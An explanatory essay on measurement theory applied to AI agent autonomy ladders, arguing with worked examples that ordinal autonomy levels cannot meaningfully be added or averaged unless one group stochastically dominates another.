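# Why ordinal levels of AI autonomy cannot meaningfully be added or averaged

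## Autonomy ladders and the types of measurement scale

An autonomy ladder is a numbered list of levels, each with a description, that sorts AI systems from less to more autonomous. Several research groups have published ladders for AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. The numbers stand in for the longer descriptions, so people who write rules about agents can write "no higher than Level 3" in a policy.

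Some frameworks add an agent's autonomy level to other scores, or average levels over several agents. Measurement theory studies when the result of such arithmetic depends on the things being measured and when it only reflects the choice of numbers. Its central test is to replace the numbers with others that would have served equally well and see which statements stay true. If a ladder's levels record only an order, any numbers in the same order would serve equally well, so a sum or an average can favour one system under one set of numbers and a different system under another.

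### A ladder of five user roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They therefore name their five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs unattended.

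To make the levels comparable, they vary only the user's role. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and it gets the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

At Level 1 the user is the operator, who plans the work, opens the browser and chooses the datasets. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request or completes lines of code, and does nothing the user has not asked for or approved. At Level 2 the user and the agent collaborate. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and divides the tasks, and both work in parallel. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

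At Level 3 the user may no longer be able to take over. The user acts as a consultant, who can comment on the plan, answer questions, pause the agent and ask for changes, but cannot freely edit what the agent produces. At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without seeking feedback, and contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. For example, a Level 3 agent may ask what format the user wants for a report, while a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent works around every obstacle alone, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot give input.

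Feng and colleagues propose two uses for the ladder. One is an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body attests the highest level at which a given agent will operate in a given environment. The other is an assisted evaluation, which finds an agent's level. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from any user, and the agent counts as Level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, as at Level 4. If it still falls short, the user adds the kind of feedback that belongs to Level 3, and so on down. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

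### What the numerals record

Other ladders label their levels differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has six levels, A.0 to A.5, adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation, which are numbered 0 to 5. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has five levels, marked with stars instead of numerals. They run from a "simple processor", where the model has no influence on the flow of the program, to a "fully autonomous agent" that writes and executes new code.

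The lowest rung is 1 on one ladder, 0 on another and a row of stars on a third, and none of these labels is wrong. If Feng and colleagues had started from 0, a certificate for consultant-level agents would read "Level 2" instead of "Level 3" and would permit the same agents. Letters from A to E would work too. The numeral 3 only marks the consultant's place in the order, above the collaborator and below the approver.

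The assisted evaluation does not supply a unit. An agent one level higher passes one round earlier, but there are as many rounds as there are roles on the list, and the list could have been longer. If Feng and colleagues had split the consultant into a user who comments only on the opening plan and a user who also comments along the way, the approver would have moved from level 4 to level 5 without any change in how agents behave.

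Measurement theory has a precise way of putting this. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, treat measurement as a mapping from things to numbers under which relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. With weights, the relation among things might be "is less heavy than", and the relation among numbers "is less than". For agents, write $a \succsim b$ for "agent $a$ is at least as autonomous as agent $b$". A numbering $f$ then represents the order if, for every pair of agents,

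$$f(a) \ge f(b) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a \succsim b.$$

Many agents can share one number, as many objects share one weight.

After showing that such a mapping exists, we still have to find which other numberings would represent the same facts equally well. Suppes and Zinnes call this the uniqueness problem. If $\varphi$ is any increasing function, meaning one that always sends a larger number to a larger number, then $\varphi(f(a)) \ge \varphi(f(b))$ exactly when $f(a) \ge f(b)$, so the new numbers represent the order as faithfully as the old ones. The function need not follow a neat rule. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of turning 1, 3, 5 and 7 into −5, 5, 289 and 993, which is legitimate if only order matters.

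Recoding a ladder means replacing its numbers with new ones in the same order. Measurement theorists use the wider term "admissible transformation" for any renumbering that a scale permits, and different scales permit different ones.

### Stevens's four types of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by which changes to their numerals would leave them intact. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was answering a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, mostly because its members disagreed about what measurement was. He replied that measurement comes in several kinds, all of which assign numerals to things according to a rule.

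| Scale type | Everyday example | Permitted renumbering | As a formula | Statements that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Any one-to-one $f$ | "These two are different players" |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Any increasing $f$ | Also: "this mineral is harder than that one" |
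| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | A new unit and a new zero | $f(x) = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Also: "it warmed up twice as much today as yesterday" |
| Ratio | Length, weight | A new unit only | $f(x) = ax$, with $a > 0$ | Also: "this plank is twice as long as that one" |

Scale types further down the table permit fewer renumberings, so more statements hold up under all of them. Stevens also listed which statistics suit each type, and statisticians have argued over those rules ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, for example, criticize them in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

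Each type of scale also requires some operation on the things being measured. A nominal scale requires only a way to tell whether two things are the same in the relevant respect. An ordinal scale requires a way to tell which of two things has more of the property, such as a scratch test for the hardness of minerals. An interval scale also requires a way to tell whether two differences are equal, which thermometers provide through equal volumes of expansion. A ratio scale also requires a way to tell whether two ratios are equal.

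Suppes and Zinnes state that someone who knows only the numbers, and not the facts they represent, cannot determine the scale type. For example, a 4 could be a length on a ruler or a level on an autonomy ladder.

Stevens ended his paper with a test for any scale, which is to change its values and check whether it still serves its purpose. For example, the ladder of Feng and colleagues could be used to admit agents up to the consultant role and reject the rest.

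A rule that admits agents up to level 3 of a five-level autonomy ladder still admits the same agents if ten is added to every level and the limit becomes 13. A ratio scale does not allow adding a constant, so by Stevens's test the ladder is not a ratio scale. The rule also admits the same agents if every level is squared and the limit becomes 9. An interval scale does not allow squaring, so the ladder is not an interval scale either. Swapping the numbers of the collaborator and the approver does change the result, because a limit of 3 then admits agents that ask only for approvals and excludes agents that share the work with their user. The ladder is therefore ordinal, since its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order. This assumes that it puts agents in a single order at all, which is open to doubt.

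This diagnosis depends on what the ladder is for, and someone could object that the ladder is also meant to indicate how much autonomy an agent has. They would then need an operation for comparing the sizes of the steps, and the five role descriptions do not contain one. The descriptions specify who plans, who can interrupt and who must approve, which shows that the user's part shrinks at each level. But they give no way to check whether it shrinks as much between collaborator and consultant as between approver and observer.

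### Which statements are meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation, or permitted renumbering, of the scales it mentions. Fred Roberts, a measurement theorist at Rutgers University, calls a statement meaningless if its truth or falsity can depend on which version of the scales one uses, in the abstract of a 2009 talk at DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers.

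The statement "Level 4 is above Level 2" is meaningful because it stays true under every increasing transformation $f$ of the level numbers. By definition, an increasing $f$ gives $f(4) > f(2)$. Shifting the levels to start from 0 turns 4 and 2 into 3 and 1, and squaring them gives 16 and 4. Either way, the approver at Level 4 stays above the collaborator at Level 2.

The statement "Level 4 is twice Level 2" is true on the published numbering, since 4 is 2 × 2. If Feng and colleagues had counted from 0, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, the approver would be 3 and the collaborator 1, so the higher level would be three times the lower. With the squared numbers, it is four times the lower. The statement is meaningless because it is true under one permitted numbering and false under others.

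Their ladder has a true zero, as a ratio scale must, because its bottom level, A.0, is labelled "No autonomy". But ratios also require some fact about how far each level lies from zero. If everyone agrees to keep A.0 at 0 and to treat the other levels only as ordered, then 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 are equally good numberings. A.4 is twice A.2 on the first and four times A.2 on the second.

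The same test separates meaningful from meaningless statements about temperature. Suppes and Zinnes consider the claim that the ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's is 1.10. This is true if the maxima are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, but in Celsius they are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. The ratio of two temperature *differences* is the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

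The test applies to whole statements, not to operations, so nobody can settle whether adding is allowed on a given scale until they know what the sum is for. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is meaningful to say that the average maximum temperature was higher in January than in February, although the calculation adds up dozens of readings. It is not meaningful to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the claim is true, since 1 + 2 is more than 2. If the zero moves by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the claim is false.

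"Meaningless" is a technical term here and does not mean "false". *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives Roberts's example of a person who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. By the same standard, "Level 2 is above Level 4" is meaningful and false.

A statement that is meaningless in this sense can still be useful. A remark that today is ten per cent hotter than yesterday, in Fahrenheit, may well persuade somebody to take a hat. A meaningless statement also becomes definitely true or false once the speaker fixes the numbering, so "the approver's number is twice the collaborator's on the published ladder" is correct. Suppes and Zinnes point out that the temperature remark describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. If the choice were not arbitrary, they argue, a meteorologist could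 run an experiment to discover whether Fahrenheit or Celsius was the right scale, which is absurd. The equivalent for autonomy would be a trial on agents to find out whether the consultant is really a 3 or, counting from zero, a 2.

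## Whether an autonomy ladder puts systems in a single order

An ordinal scale records an order that already exists among the things it describes. Because numbers are always ordered, an autonomy ladder with numbered levels will appear to rank any agents placed on it, even if those agents have no order among themselves.

Agents have a single order of autonomy exactly when the relation "at least as autonomous as", written $\succsim$, is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two agents $a$ and $b$, either $a \succsim b$ or $b \succsim a$, or both if they tie. It is transitive if $a \succsim c$ whenever $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$. Numbers compared by size meet both conditions, so no numbering can represent a relation that fails one of them.

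For a finite group of agents, completeness and transitivity are also enough. We can give each agent a number equal to how many agents in the group, including itself, it is at least as autonomous as. If $a \succsim c$, transitivity means $a$ matches or exceeds every agent that $c$ does, so $a$'s number is at least as large as $c$'s. If $a \succsim c$ is false, then $c \succsim a$ by completeness, so $c$ matches or exceeds every agent that $a$ does. The count for $c$ also includes $c$ itself, which the count for $a$ does not, so $c$'s number is larger.

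Whether a relation meets the conditions for a single order is a question of fact. Mineralogists can number minerals by hardness because scratch tests give consistent results. If topaz scratched quartz, quartz scratched glass and glass scratched topaz, no hardness numbers could fit the results. Autonomy has no comparable test, so the order has to come from the level descriptions.

### What a level description combines

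Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level descriptions cover two attributes of an AI agent's autonomy, how much the system does and what part its principal still plays. Their definition of autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control, sounds like only one.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Dictates every action |
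| A.1 | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | The majority of tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

The two columns change together on the ladder, but developers can change one without the other. An agent might perform the majority of tasks, as at A.3, while its principal has to be ready to take control at any time, as at A.2. An unsupervised email filter performs a single automated task, which suggests A.1. But if filtering is its only assigned task, it performs all its tasks without oversight, as A.5 describes.

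People combined attributes in one ladder long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. Their list of ten levels became a standard reference in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a paper on which functions engineers should automate and how far.

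In the later version, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 on, it acts by itself. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

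Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in the human's power to stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 in when the computer reports what it did. Suppose one system allows ten seconds for a veto and then reports only on request, while another allows no veto but always reports. The first gives its operator more power before the action but less knowledge afterwards, and the ten levels do not settle which system is more automated.

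Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and give each function its own level of automation.

### Ten applications, compared attribute by attribute

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) grades each attribute of autonomy separately. Two attributes concern impact (the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach) and three concern oversight. Orchestration covers how freely the agents in a system interact, human-in-the-loop covers how often they consult a person, and observability covers how well a person can see what the agents are doing. Each attribute has a lower, middle and higher grade of autonomy. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, by reading the code instead of running it, and agreed on a grade for each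 attribute.

Two of the ten, GPT-Academic and AutoTx, show the difficulty.

| Attribute | GPT-Academic | AutoTx | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Runs code, so can take arbitrary actions (higher) | Uses preset tools (middle) | GPT-Academic |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the local machine (higher) | Runs in a protected container (middle) | GPT-Academic |
| Orchestration | No limit on interactions (higher) | Flexible but finite interactions (middle) | GPT-Academic |
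| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user (lower) | Never consults the user (higher) | AutoTx |
| Observability | Logs (middle) | Logs (middle) | Neither |

GPT-Academic can do more than AutoTx but consults its user at every step, while AutoTx never consults anyone. A security engineer worried about the damage one bad step could do might call GPT-Academic more autonomous, and a regulator who wants a person to see each step might call AutoTx more autonomous. The grades do not settle this disagreement, which is about how much each attribute matters.

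Without weights, one agent clearly ranks at or above another only if it is at least as high on every attribute. This gives a partial order, which is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. Of the 45 pairs among the ten applications, the consensus grades order 20, including two exact ties, and leave 25 unranked.

Leaving impact out of the definition of autonomy would not put this sample in a single order, although what an agent can do is arguably a different matter from who controls it. On the three oversight attributes alone, 20 of the 45 pairs of applications still have no order. The two impact attributes, actions and environment, do put all ten applications in a single order, with GraphRag_Ollama lowest, then AutoTx, then Dream Team, and the other seven tied at the top.

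Narrowing autonomy further, to the human-in-the-loop attribute alone, does put every pair of systems in order. This attribute is close to the user's role, on which Feng and colleagues base their ladder. But even it is hard to grade. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

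Another response is to count attributes, and call one agent more autonomous than another if it is higher on more attributes than it is lower. That makes every pair comparable. For these ten applications it also gives a consistent ranking in three tiers, with GPT-Academic in the top tier and AutoTx in the middle one. In general, however, counting can violate transitivity. Consider three imaginary agents rated on three of the attributes:

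| Agent | Actions | Orchestration | Human-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Higher | Middle | Lower |
| Q | Lower | Higher | Middle |
| R | Middle | Lower | Higher |

Q is above P on orchestration and human-in-the-loop, R is above Q on actions and human-in-the-loop, and P is above R on actions and orchestration. If the system that is higher on more attributes ranks higher, Q outranks P, P outranks R, and R outranks Q, so no level numbers can represent the result. Fixed weights, or a rule that one attribute always comes first, would avoid the circle, but either requires someone to decide what matters before assigning a level.

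### What the driving standard says about order

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their ladder from the levels of driving automation. SAE International defines those levels in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose current edition dates from 2021. SAE states there that level assignments are "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional". The levels imply no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. SAE also says it is incorrect to describe a feature as Level 2.5, which is the result of averaging Level 2 and Level 3.

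These reasons don't justify the word "nominal". On a nominal scale the numerals only tell things apart, so SAE could swap the labels of Levels 1 and 4 and lose nothing. But the same document refers to "the lower two levels", "the upper three levels", and any vehicle with a "Level 2 or higher" system. These phrases only make sense if the levels are ordered, and the definitions do order them, because each level up to 4 transfers one more part of the driving from the human to the system. SAE is right that this is not an order of quality.

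That order leaves out the conditions under which a system is designed to operate, such as roads, speeds and weather. SAE International treats these conditions as a separate axis from the division of roles, but its taxonomy collapses the two into a single set of levels "for simplicity". For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs considerably more capable technology. The shuttle ranks higher on division of roles but lower on conditions. SAE therefore requires both the level and the conditions to describe any feature between Levels 1 and 4 accurately.

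### The Guttman test

A ladder that combines several attributes still produces a single order when the attributes are cumulative, so that any system that meets the requirement for level $k$ also meets the requirements for all lower levels. The sociologist Louis Guttman described such scales in 1944. On a perfect Guttman scale, you can infer every attribute from the level number alone, because a system at level 3 must meet the first three requirements and no others.

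The driving levels have this structure on paper. "Fallback" in the table means responding when the system fails or leaves the conditions its designers built it for.

| Level | Controls steering or speed | Controls both | Watches the road and responds | Performs fallback | Works in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
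| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five requirements could combine in 24 ways, since controlling both steering and speed implies controlling one of them, but the ladder has only six levels. A cruise control that worked on every road and in all weather would meet only the first and last requirements. It would count as Level 1, and that rating would not show that it worked in all conditions.

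With real data, Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility shows how closely a set of systems fits the cumulative pattern:

$$CR = 1 - \frac{\text{answers that break the pattern}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Researchers have often taken 0.90 as the minimum for an acceptable scale.

We can try this on the ten AutoGen applications. Each three-grade attribute gives two yes-or-no questions, whether an application is at least middle and whether it is above middle. Every application is at least middle on actions and none is above middle on observability, so only eight of the ten questions distinguish the applications, giving 80 answers. If we order the questions from most to least often answered yes and match each application to the nearest cumulative pattern, nine answers do not fit, so the coefficient is $1 - 9/80$, or about 0.89. Including the two questions on which all the applications agree raises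 it to 0.91, so uninformative questions can easily push a scale past the threshold.

Both figures look respectable even though more than half of the pairs of systems have no order. The coefficient counts individual answers, and one unusual answer can leave a system with no order relative to many others. GPT-Academic breaks the pattern on only two answers, both about consulting the user, yet it can't be ranked against eight of the other nine applications. The share of pairs with an order is therefore the more direct check of whether a ladder ranks agents.

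Either check needs separate information about each requirement. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose for their ladder does not collect this information, because the evaluator starts with no user help and stops at the first level where the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds with a user who only approves its actions might do worse with one who edits its plan, but the evaluator would stop before testing the second case.

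### Do raters agree on the grades?

Some breaks in the pattern could come from rating errors, so agreement among raters matters. Cihon and colleagues report it as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 across all attributes, which they describe as substantial. For individual attributes, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

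The low figure for actions may partly reflect the sample. The consensus grade for actions was "higher" for eight of the ten applications, and kappa tends to fall when most cases belong to one category, because raters would then often agree by chance. With three raters and ten applications, all of these values are rough. They also describe agreement on single attributes, and no published study seems to report how well raters agree when they place the same AI agents on a single ladder, such as those of Feng and colleagues or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

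The driving standard avoids the problem by not relying on raters. SAE International states that levels are assigned rather than measured, and that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. The level records what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The levels therefore rank intended designs rather than observed behaviour.

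### The case against levels, and the replies

Human-factors researchers raised similar objections before language-model agents existed. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) count among the myths that autonomy has one dimension and that it has clearly separated levels. They distinguish at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can look after itself, and self-directedness, which is how far it acts without others steering it. A cleaning robot that recharges itself but goes only where its owner sends it is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness, while an agent that chooses its own tasks but keeps needing rescuing is the reverse. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, raised the possibility of giving up levels as a basis for design.

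Defenders of levels reply that designers need some way to describe the options between fully manual and fully automatic control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a simulated control task, used a taxonomy of levels to describe them. Earlier work had usually assigned each task to either the human or the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved, so that they would understand the situation better and cope better when they had to take over. This is a good reason to list the possible arrangements, but the list does not have to be ordered. An experimenter can compare how people perform under each arrangement without first ranking the arrangements.

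The other main defence of autonomy ladders is that they make communication easier. SAE International describes its levels as a shorthand that saves considerable time and effort, and as a way to clarify the driver's role and the scope of laws. The levels can also do this without being ordered, as long as everyone reads "Level 3" as the same description.

Rules that treat higher levels differently from lower ones need the levels to be in order. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the think tank Interface proposes five levels for deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Each level combines the scope of the agent's functions, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Liability would rest more with users at levels 1 to 3 and shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5, where users have less control. Interface argues that this would help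 courts see what each party could have prevented, but acknowledges that making the levels measurable is a key challenge.

The proposal works as intended only if users have less control over every agent at levels 4 and 5 than over any agent at a lower level. An agent that only schedules meetings, but does so without asking anyone, has the narrow scope of a low level and the independence of a high one. If a court assigned its level by scope, its user could be liable for actions they had no chance to stop.

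## What a sum or average on one ladder assumes

Suppose a ladder puts a group of agents in a single order, and everyone agrees on each agent's level. A company that runs many agents may then want one figure for all of them, usually the average level. Researchers also average levels to compare kinds of task or follow a trend. But an average depends on the distances between levels as well as their order, so anyone who calculates one is assuming those distances, often without noticing.

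### An average is a weighted total of shares

Take the five-level ladder of Feng and colleagues, and let $f(k)$ be the number that stands for level $k$. On the published numbering, $f(k)$ is simply $k$. The step size $d_k = f(k) - f(k-1)$ is the distance from level $k-1$ up to level $k$. An agent at level 4 is three steps above the bottom, so its number is

$$f(4) = f(1) + d_2 + d_3 + d_4.$$

The number of any other agent breaks up in the same way. If we add up the numbers for a whole fleet, the step $d_3$ appears once for every agent at level 3 or higher and never for an agent below it. Dividing by the size of the fleet turns that count into a share. Writing $S_k$ for the share of agents at or above level $k$, we get

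$$\text{mean} = f(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \left[f(k) - f(k-1)\right] S_k = f(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{5} d_k S_k.$$

The average is therefore the lowest level's number plus a weighted total of four shares, where the weights are the step sizes. Numbering the levels 1 to 5 makes every weight 1, so an average of 2.8 means the four shares add up to 1.8.

Giving every step between levels equal weight is a substantive assumption. It means that moving ten agents from level 2 to level 3, where the user loses the power to take over, raises the average as much as moving ten from level 3 to level 4, where the user loses the chance to give feedback on the plan.

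### Two fleets that change places

Fleet A has five agents, all at level 3. Fleet B has two agents at level 1 and three at level 4. The averages are 3.0 and 2.8, so fleet A looks slightly more autonomous.

If we renumber the levels as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which keeps their order, fleet A still averages 3.0. Fleet B now averages $(1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.4$, more than fleet A, although no agent has changed.

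The shares show where the reversal comes from.

| Step | Share of fleet A at or above the upper level | Share of fleet B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 60% | +40 points |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 60% | +40 points |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 60% | −60 points |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Fleet A's average therefore exceeds fleet B's by $0.4d_2 + 0.4d_3 - 0.6d_4$, which is 0.2 when all the steps are 1. If $d_2$ and $d_3$ are equal, fleet B has the higher average once $d_4$, the step from 3 to 4, is more than a third larger than each of them. The step from 4 to 5 makes no difference, since neither fleet has an agent at level 5.

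Someone could argue for either result. If the worst thing a user can lose is the power to take over, the step from 2 to 3 is the larger one and fleet A should rank higher. But a user who rarely takes over and often comments on plans might think the step from 3 to 4 is larger, and then fleet B may rank higher. The average ranks fleet A higher only because the levels happen to have consecutive numbers.

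We can also ask how uneven the steps must be before the order changes. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, work this out for survey answers, such as ratings of life satisfaction from 0 to 10, where the same problem arises. They measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the steps, divided by the largest standard deviation possible for a scale of that length. The result is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. With $K$ levels, the smallest unevenness that brings two averages level is

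$$C^* = \frac{|\text{difference between the averages}|}{(\text{range of the scale}) \times \sqrt{(K-2)\,V}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the entries in the last column of the table. (The formula holds as long as the renumbering it leads to keeps every step positive, as it does here.) For the two fleets, the difference is 0.2, the range is 4 and $V$ is 0.1675, which gives about 0.07. The renumbering that achieves this is roughly 1, 1.90, 2.79, 3.99 and 5. Few people could say with confidence that the published numbers describe the ladder better than those do.

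A wider gap is much harder to close. Suppose fleet C has four agents at level 1 and one at level 4, for an average of 1.6. Because it has a level 4 agent, some renumbering will put its average above fleet A's. But the step from level 3 to level 4 would have to be more than eight times as large as each of the two steps below it, and $C^*$ is about 0.44.

### When the order of two averages is safe

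Some comparisons of averages give the same result under every renumbering that keeps the levels in order. These are the comparisons in which one group stochastically dominates the other, meaning it has at least as large a share of members at or above every level, and a larger share at some level. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the usual textbook definition, which uses shares at or below each value and so reverses the inequality.

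To prove this, let $D_k$ be group A's share at or above level $k$ minus group B's. The number for the lowest level cancels, which leaves

$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = \sum_{k=2}^{K} d_k D_k.$$

A recoding can give the steps $d_k$ any positive sizes, but it cannot change the shares.

If A dominates B, no $D_k$ is negative and at least one is positive. The same is true of the terms in the sum, so A has the higher average whatever the step sizes. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) states this half of the result in general form, that an increasing function of the dominating variable has the greater expected value.

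If the two groups have different shares and neither dominates, at least one $D_k$ is positive and at least one is negative. If a step with a positive $D_k$ is made large enough while the others stay fixed, its term outweighs the rest and A has the higher average. Enlarging a step with a negative $D_k$ in the same way puts B ahead. Both numberings keep the levels in order, so the order of the levels alone does not determine which group has the higher average. In the only remaining case, every $D_k$ is zero, so the groups have identical shares and tie on every numbering.

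To check quickly whether one group dominates another of the same size, you can sort each from the highest level to the lowest and compare them place by place. Fleet A dominates a fleet at levels 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 because its level is at least as high in every place. Fleet B sorts to 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, so fleet A is lower in the first three places and higher in the last two, and neither dominates.

The check also shows why some claims about a rising average are quite secure. If a company moves some of its agents up the ladder, moves none down and neither adds nor retires any, the later fleet dominates the earlier one, so the average rises on every numbering that keeps the levels in order. If some agents move up and others move down, the later fleet may not dominate, and whether the average rose may depend on the step sizes.

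Economists have debated the same point about happiness surveys for years. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, object that comparing average well-being ignores that the answers are only ordered. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) requires a valid estimate to keep its sign under every increasing transformation. Kaiser and Lepinteur use a version of the share identity for regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with several factors at once. A factor's estimated effect on the average answer is a sum of its effects on the share of people at or below each answer, weighted by the gaps between the numbers assigned to the answers. If all those effects have the same sign, no recoding that keeps the answers in order can reverse the overall effect.

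The theorem applies to the numbers that stand for levels, and it guarantees nothing about autonomy itself if autonomy is a continuous quantity and each level covers a range of it. Kaiser and Lepinteur attribute this second worry to a 2019 paper by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who pointed out that people who give the same answer may still differ. Suppose autonomy runs continuously from 1 to 6, and each level covers one unit of it. One group has all its agents at 3.0, just inside level 3. The other has half its agents at 3.9, near the top of level 3, and half at 2.9, near the top of level 2. The first group dominates on levels, but its average autonomy is 3.0 and the other's is 3.4, even though the levels are equally wide. Anyone who thinks the levels are all there is to autonomy can ignore this problem, but someone who averages levels usually wants to treat them as readings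 of a quantity.

### Differences, percentages and trends

Dominance is enough to show that one average is higher than another, but not how much higher.

Consider one fleet of five agents at three dates.

| | Levels | Average, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average, numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| April | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| July | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

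No agent moves down, so April dominates January and July dominates April, and the average rises twice on any numbering. On the published numbers it rises by 0.6 and then by 0.4, so the growth of autonomy appears to be slowing. On the second numbering it rises by 0.6 and then by 0.8, so growth appears to be speeding up. The first rise is $0.6d_2$, where $d_2$ is the step from 1 to 2, and the second is $0.4d_4$, where $d_4$ is the step from 3 to 4. Growth therefore appears to speed up only if $d_4$ is more than one and a half times $d_2$.

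Here the two rises come from different steps, so their ratio can take any positive value. If both changes affect the same steps, the ratio has limits. Kaiser and Lepinteur show that the ratio of two effects lies between the smallest and largest ratios at the individual levels, provided that no recoding can reverse the sign of the effect in the denominator. The ratio is fixed only when it is the same at every level, which is rare in practice. The claim "autonomy rose twice as fast this year as last year" therefore depends more on the numbers assigned to the levels than "autonomy rose in both years" does.

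Forecasts based on the average also depend on the numbering. Suppose the analyst expects the last quarter's rise to continue and asks when the average will reach the number for level 4. On the published numbering, the average rises by 0.4 a quarter from 2.8 and reaches 4 after three more quarters. On the other numbering, level 4 has the number 5, and the average rises by 0.8 a quarter from 3.2 and reaches 5 after 2.25 quarters.

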